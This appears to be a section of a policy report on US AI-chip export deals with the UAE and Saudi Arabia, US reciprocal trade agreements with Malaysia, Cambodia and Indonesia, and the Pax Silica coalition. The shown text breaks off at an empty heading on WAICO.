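President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025 and announced AI partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The best-known term of the UAE deal, the number of chips, comes from press reports. Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* reported that the framework would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors a year until 2027, with a possible extension to 2030. The US and the UAE also agreed on a site in Abu Dhabi for five gigawatts of data centres. Humain's recent orders imply 2.3 to 3.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the site would hold roughly 1.5 to 2 million chips, or three to four years of imports at the reported limit.

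In exchange for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Peng Xiao has also promised that G42 will match in the United States whatever it builds in the UAE. Beyond AI, the Emirati government has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy over ten years.

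The investment may have been the easiest part to concede, because investors get assets in return and Emirati money was already going to the United States. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* notes that the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX helped launch an AI infrastructure fund with Microsoft and BlackRock in September 2024, and was part of OpenAI's Stargate announcement in January 2025. Both came before the chip agreement. It is hard to know how much of the $1.4 trillion would have gone to the United States anyway.

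G42's matching promise is easier to check, but only partly. The National's *Abu Dhabi's Core42 more than triples US data centre capacity to 60MW* (2026) reports that Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary, expanded its main American site, in New York, from 18 to 60 megawatts in June 2026. That is less than a third of the first 200 megawatts due in Abu Dhabi. However, Core42 has other American sites, and G42 might also count Emirati money in Stargate toward the promise.

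The main security terms require G42 to run the chips inside its "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of technical and compliance rules it designed under Commerce Department guidelines. They also include a monitoring system, called a common operating picture, which should let American officials check that nobody is using G42's clusters in breach of export rules. Helberg called it "unprecedented" and thought it might spread to other members of Pax Silica, which the UAE has joined.

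Commerce seems to have licensed the first large order of chips months before the monitoring system that was supposed to reassure Congress was finished. In a November 2025 statement carried by the Emirati radio station Hit 96.7, G42 described its new licence as building on that system, known as a common operating picture. In February 2026 Helberg said that G42 had agreed to build one. Two months later the State Department described G42's compliance environment as already operational, but said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

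American companies have a large role in running and using the Abu Dhabi site. G42 is building the first cluster, Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the cluster will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that the site could serve about half the world's population, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). That plan is why Washington is interested in monitoring, since a Chinese company that cannot import a chip could try to rent one in Abu Dhabi.

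The Saudi terms are less extensive. Nvidia planned to supply Humain with several hundred thousand chips over five years, enough for up to 500 megawatts, starting with 18,000 of its Blackwell processors. The clearest public concession came in October 2025, when Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had given American officials detailed guarantees, including a promise not to buy Huawei equipment, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). Humain was only a few months old and had no Huawei network to remove, so it gave up much less than G42 had by making the same promise.

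### From a ceiling to actual shipments

The reported 500,000 chips a year was a limit on what Washington might allow, and companies still needed licences. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes the first large ones, which the Commerce Department granted in November 2025 for exports to both countries. Commerce cleared G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. G42's allowance was 7 per cent of the reported ceiling for one year.

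In the same month, Humain announced a much larger project, a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia that would run on Nvidia's chips and serve xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (Fortune, 2025). That arrangement suits Washington because an American company would use the chips, even though they would leave the United States.

The first Emirati shipment took about six months. Al Otaiba confirmed in May 2026 that a batch of chips had arrived and that more were on the way, but he did not say how many. He told an audience in the United States, "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away."

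### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, gave the UAE much more favorable treatment under those controls (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026).

BIS sorts countries into groups that determine how easily they can obtain sensitive American goods. It removed the UAE from two lists of countries that raise concerns about chemical, biological and missile technology, and added it to the group of close partners that includes South Korea and many European states. This change makes licence exemptions available for most goods, but BIS still requires a licence for advanced AI chips in the UAE unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list.

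The list covers Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces. They can receive chips without a licence, with no expiry date, but state-owned companies don't qualify automatically. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries also qualify: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The only Emirati companies on the list are G42 and Core42. Others can apply, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

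G42 and Core42 lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts first. If they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, they must apply again to keep it. BIS did not define "U.S. company", and export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a controlling stake. It could also try to put its most sensitive business under a separate American board.

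Bloomberg reported in September 2026, according to TNW, that G42 executives had held early talks about selling a majority stake in the firm to American companies. G42 declined to comment. It already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake.

Experts suggest that Washington may want the clause as a way out if the technology leaks to China, as something to trade in wider economic talks, or as a way to get a share of G42, as it did with Intel. The text fits the first two readings better than the third, because G42 can remain an Emirati company and ask for a renewal. But a permission that lasts only nine months makes it hard for a company to borrow money for data centres that will run for a decade.

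A sale would also undermine G42's business of offering "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, meaning computing power that they can rent while keeping legal and political control over it. American law lets investigators with a warrant demand data from American companies wherever they store it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" the pitch. The UAE has some bargaining power, since it is a large investor in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and G42's American shareholders want it to keep receiving chips.

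The rule is only limited evidence that giving up Chinese technology earns a country access to American chips. BIS praises the UAE's export controls, but it also cites a military partnership, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment, and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American war against Iran. Few other governments could offer all of that. The UAE had removed the Huawei equipment more than two years earlier, but its status changed only after it had helped in the war.

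### MGX and the president's family business

BIS also said it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed fund, for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE, so it will probably approve them. The law firm Steptoe points out that MGX still needs licences because it is not on the approved list.

MGX has a financial connection to President Trump's family. It paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, a dollar-pegged digital token issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the family. Issuers of such tokens hold the dollars that customers pay for them and can earn interest on that money, so a $2 billion order is valuable to World Liberty. Separately, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of World Liberty shortly before Trump returned to office.

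Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the rule corrupt and asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify. She said a financial disclosure showed Trump had made $263 million from the World Liberty stake sale. The Commerce Department defended the rule, citing the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support in the Iran war. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews, found no evidence in the rule that the crypto dealings had influenced it.

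Helberg answered a similar accusation in February, before the rule existed. He said the United States wants to export AI chips, so critics were wrong to assume that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had. G42 credits years of work with several American administrations.

The Democrats' case depends mainly on timing. The party's staff on the Senate Banking Committee note in a report that less than a week after the Binance deal, the Treasury announced a fast track for foreign investors, which the UAE had wanted. Five days later, Commerce rescinded the AI diffusion rule, which had limited Emirati chip purchases. But rescinding the rule also helped many countries that had not bought Trump-linked tokens, and the United States began courting G42 under President Biden.

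No investigation has found improper conduct. But in his reply, Helberg addressed only the general policy of selling chips. He didn't explain why BIS singled out one investment fund for favourable treatment, and BIS gave no reason in the rule.

### What exists on the ground

Everything after the first phase of the five-gigawatt campus "remains on paper", according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). That first phase, Stargate UAE, should reach one gigawatt and cost about $30 billion. Its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

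Construction of the first part of the campus has been quick. Within about a year of the announcement, builders had enclosed two 100-megawatt halls and started installing equipment, an executive of the developer, Khazna Data Centers, told Khaleej Times (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). In November an industry study still projected that these 200 megawatts would start operating before the end of the year, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط*. They would add about two-fifths to the UAE's current operating data centre capacity of 476 megawatts.

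The war has changed the rest of the plan. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September that the government was revising them. Four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of sites around the country. Officials were also considering air defences and underground halls. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

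Spreading the project across several sites makes it more expensive and possibly less useful. Each site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, and the largest training runs work best when the chips are close together. The UAE's greatest advantage has been its ability to build power stations and data centres together, while American developers wait years for a grid connection. At full load, the project's five gigawatts of data centres would use about a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE did in 2025.

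Humain has finished less than its targets suggest, but it has working systems. By September 2026 it was running Nvidia and AMD chips for customers in Saudi Arabia, and Adobe had agreed to move some AI work to Humain's Qualcomm hardware, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. On 22 October Humain and Nvidia expanded their partnership by up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips. About 6,000 were due by the end of the year. The other 21,000, from Nvidia's next generation, depend on final agreements, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). An unnamed American client would take 50 of the 84 megawatts.

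Humain's target for 2027 is 1.7 gigawatts, about 20 times the size of that expansion. It has started looking for tenants and outside money before it builds. The AI cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at a planned site on the Red Sea coast, and Humain wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion through a data-centre fund, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). American policy, including President Trump's threat to tax overseas data centres, adds to the uncertainty, though Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, thought that Gulf companies might gain from the turmoil.

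### A Chinese model on a platform full of American chips

On 3 September 2026, seven weeks before the expanded Nvidia deal, Humain (2026) introduced humain-m3, an Arabic language model it had commissioned from the Chinese AI company MiniMax. MiniMax made it by further training its own open-weight M3 model on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. It had the highest average score among the leading models that Humain compared on seven Arabic tests. Customers can use it through Humain Node, the company's platform for AI models, and Humain planned to release the weights publicly.

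None of this breaks the promise that Amin described in 2025, because he ruled out equipment from Huawei and humain-m3 is software from another company. The July rule would not have prevented the same thing in the UAE either, since BIS set no condition on Chinese models. No consortium in the Commerce Department's export programme could include humain-m3, so Washington holds the American companies in those consortia to a tougher standard than it is known to have applied to its biggest customers in the Gulf.

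Chinese commentator Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, said in Global Times' *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* that Chinese companies were moving from selling finished products to exporting technical standards and an ecosystem. That probably overstates the importance of one Arabic model with downloadable weights, though Humain may return to MiniMax for the next version.

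Humain was also seeking partnerships with Western developers. In the same week, Humain (2026) announced plans to host open models from Reflection, an American laboratory, and it had recently signed agreements with Microsoft and the French company Mistral. But Reflection had not yet released its first model, while MiniMax had a large one that Humain could adapt immediately. Amin seems to be hedging by seeking American chips while keeping a choice of Chinese and Western models to run on them.

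The security question is where MiniMax trained the model. If it used Humain's Nvidia chips, a Chinese laboratory would have had the kind of access to advanced computing power that American export controls are meant to prevent. If it used its own computers, Humain only bought a model. Humain's announcement did not disclose the location.

The Emirati promise sounds broader, since Reuters described it as an agreement to cut AI ties with China. But in October 2025, five months after the agreement, Alibaba opened its second data centre in Dubai to expand its cloud and AI services. The UAE may have understood the promise to cover G42 and the American-backed campus rather than every company in the country. In that case, Al Otaiba's phrase "not hedging" describes G42 more accurately than the UAE market as a whole.

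Washington got hardware exclusivity from two companies and some control over who uses that hardware. Nvidia gets the orders, Huawei loses two rich customers, and American companies rent much of the capacity. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, saw the Gulf deals as a way to tie the region's digital infrastructure to American technology instead of Chinese alternatives, but warned that without effective oversight they could end up "technically American, but strategically unaligned". A Saudi platform that runs a Chinese model on American chips comes close to that description if the choice of model matters as much as the choice of chip.

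Washington could ask for more concessions. It can raise the issue of Chinese models when G42's exemption comes up for renewal, and it has leverage over Saudi Arabia, which the July rule does not cover but which still needs American approval for its chips. A ban on Chinese models would be much harder to enforce than the ban on Huawei, because an engineer can download an open-weight model in an afternoon and give it an Arabic name, whereas inspectors can find a Huawei server in a data centre.

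## How do US trade agreements restrict Chinese technology?

The United States has signed "agreements on reciprocal trade" with Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia that commit them to follow American export controls and, to varying degrees, to copy American restrictions on imports from other countries. In return, the three countries mainly got relief from tariffs that President Trump had threatened to impose, whereas the Gulf states got chips for their concessions. The commitments are broad, but Malaysia had still not ratified its agreement in late November 2026, and the US Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs that prompted all three agreements.

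### From tariff threat to technology clause

In April 2025 Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world and invited governments to negotiate. Cambodia negotiated its rate down from 49 to 19 per cent that July, according to AKP's *Cambodia, U.S. to Further Strengthen Bilateral Trade Relations* (2025). Indonesia's rate fell from 32 to 19 per cent, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia agrees to cut trade barriers, allow data transfer in US deal* (2025). Malaysia's fell from 24 to 19 per cent.

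All three therefore ended up with the same headline tariff rate, although they made different promises about technology. Cambodia had its lower rate almost three months before it signed anything, but it had to sign to keep that rate.

Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, warned in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) that without an agreement Malaysian goods would face a tariff of 24 per cent or any higher rate Washington chose. The United States was Malaysia's largest export market and bought RM198.65 billion of its goods in 2024, including RM56.2 billion of semiconductors, which risked a separate tariff. This was coercion, because refusing would have left Malaysia worse off than before the tariffs, but the United States also offered inducements, including a zero tariff on selected products.

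The agreements also help American technology companies directly. In a joint statement published by MITI, Malaysia promised not to make American cloud providers pay into a domestic fund. The statement also mentions commercial deals for semiconductors, aerospace components and data centre equipment worth an estimated $150 billion. Indonesia agreed to recognise the United States as a country with adequate data protection, which makes it easier for American cloud companies to move Indonesians' personal data abroad.

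### The clauses side by side

The main articles of the three agreements mention neither China nor AI. They refer to "third countries", sensitive technologies and companies on American blacklists, terms that cover much of China's AI industry. The table summarises the American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), the World Trade Institute's *Cambodia* and its *Indonesia* (2026). The entry on Malaysia's communications suppliers is based on a minister's description in Bernama's *ART Agreement* (2025).

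| | Malaysia (signed October 2025) | Cambodia (signed October 2025) | Indonesia (signed February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Align with all unilateral US controls in force | Align with relevant US controls case by case, when Washington asks | Align with US controls, block unauthorised re-exports and share export data |
| Companies on US blacklists | Cooperate towards restricting dealings with them, within Malaysian law | Cooperate towards restricting dealings with them | Cooperate towards restricting dealings with them, within Indonesian law |
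| US import restrictions on other countries | Adopt equivalent restrictions or agree a timetable | Adopt similar restrictions that do not infringe Cambodia's sovereign interests | Adopt equivalent restrictions |
| Investment screening | Explore setting up a system | No screening duty, but share information on third-country investment on request | Set up and apply a system |
| Communications suppliers | Use only suppliers that do not compromise security, and consult Washington | No such duty in the main articles | Use only suppliers that do not compromise security, and consult Washington |
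| New digital trade agreements that jeopardise essential US interests | Consult Washington first | Consult Washington first | Communicate with Washington first |
| If the partner signs a trade deal that Washington sees as a threat | Washington may end the agreement and restore the April 2025 tariff if talks fail | Washington may end the agreement | Washington may end the agreement and restore the April 2025 tariff if talks fail |
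| Notice needed to leave | 180 days | Six months | 30 days |

All three countries must also make sure that their companies do not "backfill" American controls. For example, if an American company may no longer sell a part to a Chinese chipmaker, a Malaysian company should not sell it a substitute. A backfill ban can cover goods with no American content, whereas ordinary export control law restricts American goods and foreign goods that contain American technology.

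Malaysia made the broadest promise on export controls, but Indonesia accepted the most detailed enforcement duties. According to an annex published by the World Trade Institute, Indonesia must stop anyone from re-exporting goods under US export controls, or transferring them within the country, unless the exporter has permission from the US Bureau of Industry and Security or can show that it needs none. Indonesia must also create civil and criminal penalties, screen its export data for suspicious transactions, share the data with the United States, and cooperate when American officials check who is using the goods. If an Indonesian data centre tried to sell its Nvidia servers to a buyer in China without permission, Indonesian officials would have to stop the sale. These duties would overlap with the licence requirements for advanced chips that Washington has been extending to Indonesia.

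The supplier clause covers 5G and 6G network equipment, communication satellites and undersea cables, and does not name Huawei. Indonesia must consult the United States on which suppliers fail the security test. Priyandita and Lebang (2026) point out in *The information technology stakes in the US-Indonesia trade deal* that Washington has no formal veto, but that the consultations make American threat assessments a regular part of Indonesian purchasing decisions. A separate clause requires ports, logistics networks and the commercial fleet to use digital platforms that protect against data access by "other foreign governments". Indonesia also agreed to relax its shipping rules for foreign vessels that lay telecoms cables, except those linked to a "country of concern".

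Cambodia, a close partner of China, got the gentlest wording. It can weigh its sovereign interests before it copies an American import restriction, and it must align with a particular export control only if the United States asks. MITI, Malaysia's trade ministry, attributes the difference to Cambodia being a least developed country, while Malaysia is richer. That explains the customs clauses, which give Cambodia five extra years to modernise, better than the security clauses. A poor country can ban a supplier as easily as a rich one, though it may find a replacement harder to afford.

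Malaysia must consult the United States before signing certain digital trade agreements with another country, but it can sign them even if the United States objects. The stronger clause applies to new bilateral free trade agreements and "preferential economic agreements", but not to existing arrangements such as the regional trade pacts of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Indonesia's membership of WAICO would not obviously count either, because WAICO is not a trade agreement.

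### Who decides whether a partner has complied?

None of the three agreements sets up a court or an arbitration panel. If the United States thinks a partner has broken an agreement, it can review the terms and act under its own law, after consulting the partner "when practicable". Partners have the same right, but a Malaysian tariff would hurt the United States far less than an American tariff would hurt Malaysia.

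The agreements with Malaysia and Indonesia also allow either side to impose additional tariffs for reasons such as unfair trade practices or national security, even if the other side has complied fully. Washington could therefore raise the 19 per cent rate that the two countries received in return for specific promises about technology.

A cooperative government may get some reward beyond lower tariffs. Under the agreements, if Washington decides that a partner is helping on security, it "may" take this into account when it applies its export controls and investment reviews. That could mean quicker access to AI chips, but the agreements don't guarantee a licence or a number of chips, and their terms are far less specific than those G42 and Humain got.

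### China's objections and Malaysia's defence

In April 2025, Beijing warned governments not to make deals with Washington at China's expense and threatened countermeasures against those that did. In November, a month after Malaysia signed its trade agreement with the United States, China's Ministry of Commerce said it had serious concerns about parts of the agreement and urged Malaysia to consider its long-term national interests. Malaysia had good reason to listen, since it bought RM146 billion more from China than it sold there in 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *ART not ratified as US focusing on similar deals with Asean countries* (2026), and many of its factories depend on Chinese parts.

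MITI defended the agreement, saying Malaysia had kept its freedom to choose. It argued that the clause on matching American import restrictions applies only to concerns both countries share, that the two governments must talk before acting, and that Malaysian law governs any resulting action. It also denied that Washington could approve or veto Malaysia's digital agreements.

The ministry is right about the veto, but its argument about import restrictions is weaker. Under the text, the process starts when the United States considers one of its own measures relevant to its security and notifies Malaysia. Malaysia then "shall" adopt a measure with equivalent effect or agree a timetable. The clause's stated purpose is to address a "shared" concern, but it doesn't specify who decides whether a concern is shared. Indonesia's version refers to a concern "identified by the Parties", which is clearer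 and gives Jakarta a better argument for refusing.

In the Malaysian parliament, MP Wee Ka Siong argued that Malaysia would have to follow American sanctions on China, Iran or Russia. Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, replied that the supplier clause only required Malaysia to consult. She also told parliament that since the signing, neither her ministry nor the communications regulator had instructed anyone to use or avoid Huawei, according to Newswav's *Deputy minister*. She spoke within weeks of the signing, before the agreement had any legal effect, so her statement is better evidence of Malaysia's intentions than of how the clause would work.

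### Looser agreements with allies

Washington put much less in writing with its allies. In September and October 2025 it signed a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with each of the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. The deals are memoranda of understanding that set out joint work on AI, quantum computing and other fields but create no legal obligations. The Japanese and South Korean deals also cover promoting AI exports, from hardware to applications, and protecting sensitive technology. No clause requires the allies to copy American import restrictions or lets Washington raise a tariff if they buy from a Chinese supplier.

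Allies needed less persuasion, since all three already had their own export controls and Britain had decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks. But a memorandum gives an ally little protection. In December 2025 the United States suspended the British deal because it was unhappy with wider trade talks, including over Britain's digital services tax and food standards, neither of which concerned Chinese technology. Britain had no legal right to the cooperation it lost, and the suspension showed that Washington would use AI cooperation as leverage in trade talks with one of its closest partners.

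Japan and South Korea face more pressure over money. Both secured 15 per cent tariffs in separate deals, Japan by promising to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea by promising $350 billion. According to *Status of Asian nations' trade talks with Trump* (2026), American officials said in November 2026 that Japan's rate could rise to 20 per cent if it fell short of its commitments, including those on investment.

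Tariff threats can achieve little when a country's factories depend on China, as Vietnam's do. Washington has pressed Vietnam for more than a year to use fewer Chinese components in its electronics. Vietnam has instead offered to buy American aircraft, energy and farm products, and its imports from China have reached a record high.

### What the Supreme Court changed

Indonesia signed its trade agreement with the United States on 19 February 2026. The White House celebrated the removal of Indonesian tariffs on more than 99 per cent of American products in *Trump Administration Finalizes Trade Deal with Indonesia* (2026). On 20 February, the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose the reciprocal tariffs.

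The judges ruled on the president's powers and did not cancel any agreement with a foreign government, but they removed the main reason to have one. Trump replaced the reciprocal tariffs with a temporary 10 per cent tariff on imports from every country, under a provision called Section 122, so countries that had signed agreements faced the same rate as those that had refused. The ruling also weakened the penalty in the Malaysian and Indonesian agreements, under which Washington could restore the tariffs of April 2025, because it no longer had the legal power to do so in the same way.

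Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 15 March that the country's reciprocal trade deal with the US was not on hold but "null and void", according to The New Indian Express' *Malaysia exits US reciprocal trade deal after Supreme Court ruling*. Several news outlets reported that Malaysia was the first country to leave such a deal.

The agreement had never taken effect, so Malaysia had not really left it. When the two governments signed it in October 2025, American officials expected to complete the domestic procedures "in the coming weeks", according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. It was to start 60 days after both sides confirmed in writing that they had completed these procedures. By January 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry was reviewing how the clauses would affect sovereignty and the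 country's non-aligned foreign policy, according to Malay Mail's *Miti reviews ART’s impact on sovereignty, market access and regulations* (2026). Malay Mail's *Malaysia-US trade pact to take effect only after exchange of ratification notices* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim wanted clear written assurances before going ahead. In early February, before the ruling, Johari said that the Americans had not ratified the agreement either, because they were "too busy" getting other ASEAN countries to sign, and that a cost-benefit study could take up to a year.

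Malaysian officials later went back to treating the agreement as unfinished. In June, Johari told parliament that trade with the United States had grown 10.1 per cent in the first four months of the year although the pact remained unratified, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). The delay had done Malaysia little harm by then. In July, he promised to consult members of parliament before any decision on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026).

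Meanwhile, Washington was rebuilding its leverage under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs after an investigation into unfair trade practices. In March it opened one investigation into excess manufacturing capacity and another into forced labour. Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia were among the targets of the first even though they had signed agreements, according to Zee News' *Malaysia pulls out of trade deal with US* (2026). The administration also warned governments not to abandon their deals.

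The temporary tariff expired on 24 July. The same day, the United States imposed tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent on 60 economies over forced labour, including 10 per cent on Malaysia, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026).

On 25 November, USTR proposed further tariffs on 14 economies over excess capacity. According to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'*, Malaysia faced a tariff of up to 18 per cent, or up to 25 per cent if USTR was dissatisfied with the continuing talks and with Malaysia's commitments under the reciprocal trade agreement. The higher rate therefore depended partly on an agreement that Johari had declared dead in March.

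Johari also appealed to the agreement, arguing that Malaysia had been among the first to sign and that the total tariff, including the forced-labour tariff, must not exceed the promised 19 per cent. The argument is legally weak, since the agreement is not in force and would allow extra tariffs if it were, but it may work better as a political appeal. The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027* reports that he made the argument at an event for a new assembly plant of BYD, the Chinese carmaker, which suggests that Malaysia has no plan to keep Chinese industry out while it negotiates.

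The proposed rates are indicative. USTR will take written comments until 5 January 2027 and expects to set the final rate in the first quarter, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%*. The economist Geoffrey Williams told a Malaysian newspaper that Malaysia had weakened its position by retreating from trade liberalisation after the court ruling. But Japan, which kept to its deal, was on the same list of 14.

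Priyandita and Lebang predicted in February that the technology clauses in Indonesia's agreement would outlast the tariffs. That is plausible, since governments tend to keep new purchasing rules and export-control offices once they have set them up. Malaysia's experience suggests the clauses might not last, because a government that never ratifies an agreement has no need to create those rules and offices.

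### If Washington restricted a Chinese AI supplier tomorrow

Suppose that in December 2026 Washington acts against a Chinese company that sells AI servers and rents out cloud computing in Malaysia. Malaysia would have no duty to act under the agreement, which is not in force. American export law would still apply to any American chips involved. Malaysian officials would also know that USTR was about to choose between tariff rates of 18 and 25 per cent. Malaysia exported about RM233 billion of goods to the United States in 2025, so the seven-point difference could come to RM16 billion a year if it applied to all of them. The real figure would be lower because semiconductors are exempt for now.

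If the agreement were in force, Malaysia's duties would depend on what kind of restriction Washington had chosen.

An import ban would trigger the strictest clause. If Washington barred the company's servers and cloud services from the American market on security grounds and notified Malaysia, Malaysia would have to adopt restrictions of equivalent effect or agree on a timetable with Washington. It could ask for several years to let hospitals and universities move their data, or reply that it did not share the concern. If Washington rejected that reply, no judge would settle the dispute. The United States could raise tariffs, and either side could end the agreement with 180 days' notice.

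Washington might instead put the company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology. Malaysia would then have to keep its own companies from supplying what American ones no longer could. A factory in Penang that makes power units for the Chinese servers might lose a customer. Malaysians could still buy the company's products, because the Entity List restricts only sales to a company. Malaysia's separate promise to cooperate "with a view to restricting transactions" could cover purchases, but it sets no deadline and applies only as far as Malaysian law allows.

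If the company also made network equipment, the supplier clause would require Malaysia to consult Washington on whether the equipment was safe. Malaysia says it could then buy the equipment anyway. The clause might also cover an AI data centre, because its list of examples is not exhaustive.

A Malaysian ministry that had already downloaded the company's open-weight model could probably keep using it, because it would not be importing or paying for anything. The United States could ask Malaysia to forbid this, but the agreement's main articles contain no clause written for a free file already on a Malaysian server.

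## Must countries choose between the American and Chinese AI coalitions?

Countries have not had to choose so far. The State Department says publicly that a country cannot be a trusted partner in Pax Silica, the American-led coalition, while taking a substantive part in a rival project. But Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, the organisation founded on China's initiative, and is not known to have been penalised. Indonesia, Singapore and others have joined only one of the two and have kept doing business with both sides.

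Governments have signed four different documents, which press reports sometimes mix up:

| Document | Date | Signatories | What a government does by signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, 26 by December 2026 | Joins the American coalition and supports its aims on supply chains and technology security |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Supports light regulation and closer work with Washington on AI |
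| WAICO founding agreement | July 2026 | 29 at first, 37 or 38 later | Joins an organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Accepts shared definitions of what to protect and agrees to set up working groups |

### What Pax Silica offers and asks

Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* say they want to reduce "excessive dependencies", find reliable suppliers, and protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". They will also "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full AI stack. The declaration is non-binding and does not name China, but it includes complaints that Washington often makes about Chinese industry, such as overcapacity and dumping. It sets up no budget, secretariat or voting rules, and has no clause about joining other organisations.

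The founders were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF (2026). Jacob Helberg, who leads the initiative at the State Department, described it at a CSIS event as an economic security coalition between "the world's most technologically advanced economies". That description fits the founders better than the current membership. Qatar, the UAE and India joined in early 2026, and Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway followed in the spring. Ten more partners, including Germany, Chile, El Salvador and Kazakhstan, joined around a June summit in Washington.

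Helberg put the number of signatories at 26 on 1 December, according to Daily Tribune's *Philippines holds final say on Clark AI hub as talks continue* (2026). That total appears to include the European Union as well as several of its members. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the Commission signed on the EU's behalf. Italy joined in July, and Paraguay was the most recent to sign. Lithuania may be next, since its foreign ministry proposed joining in August, according to the Office of the Government of Lithuania's *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026).

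The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in March that Pax Silica was always more about AI than semiconductors and appeared to be the front end of the effort to promote the American technology stack. That would help explain why Washington wants members like El Salvador, which makes no advanced chips but could buy American AI.

The coalition's own resources are small. Helberg said it had launched a $250 million fund and Foundry School, which trains workers in advanced manufacturing. The fund would cover a fortieth of the cost of the data centre project that Kazakhstan is planning with an American developer. Members can also look at shared investment opportunities in AI projects, according to Outlook Business, citing Reuters.

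The declaration does not entitle members to AI chips, and a country can get them without signing. Saudi Arabia has not signed, but Humain is buying tens of thousands of Nvidia processors. The UAE has signed, but its easier access to chips comes from a Commerce Department rule that covers only the UAE. The UAE has also proposed a system for Pax Silica that would let partners verify where advanced American chips are and who is using them, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). If other members adopted it, they would accept a kind of inspection that the declaration does not mention.

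Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that critics have called the initiative non-binding, unfocused, too centred on the United States and inconsistent in whom it admits, with Canada and Mexico left out. Bean still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. Its loose terms may explain its growth, because a government that signs can take part while giving up very little, at least on paper.

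### What WAICO offers and asks

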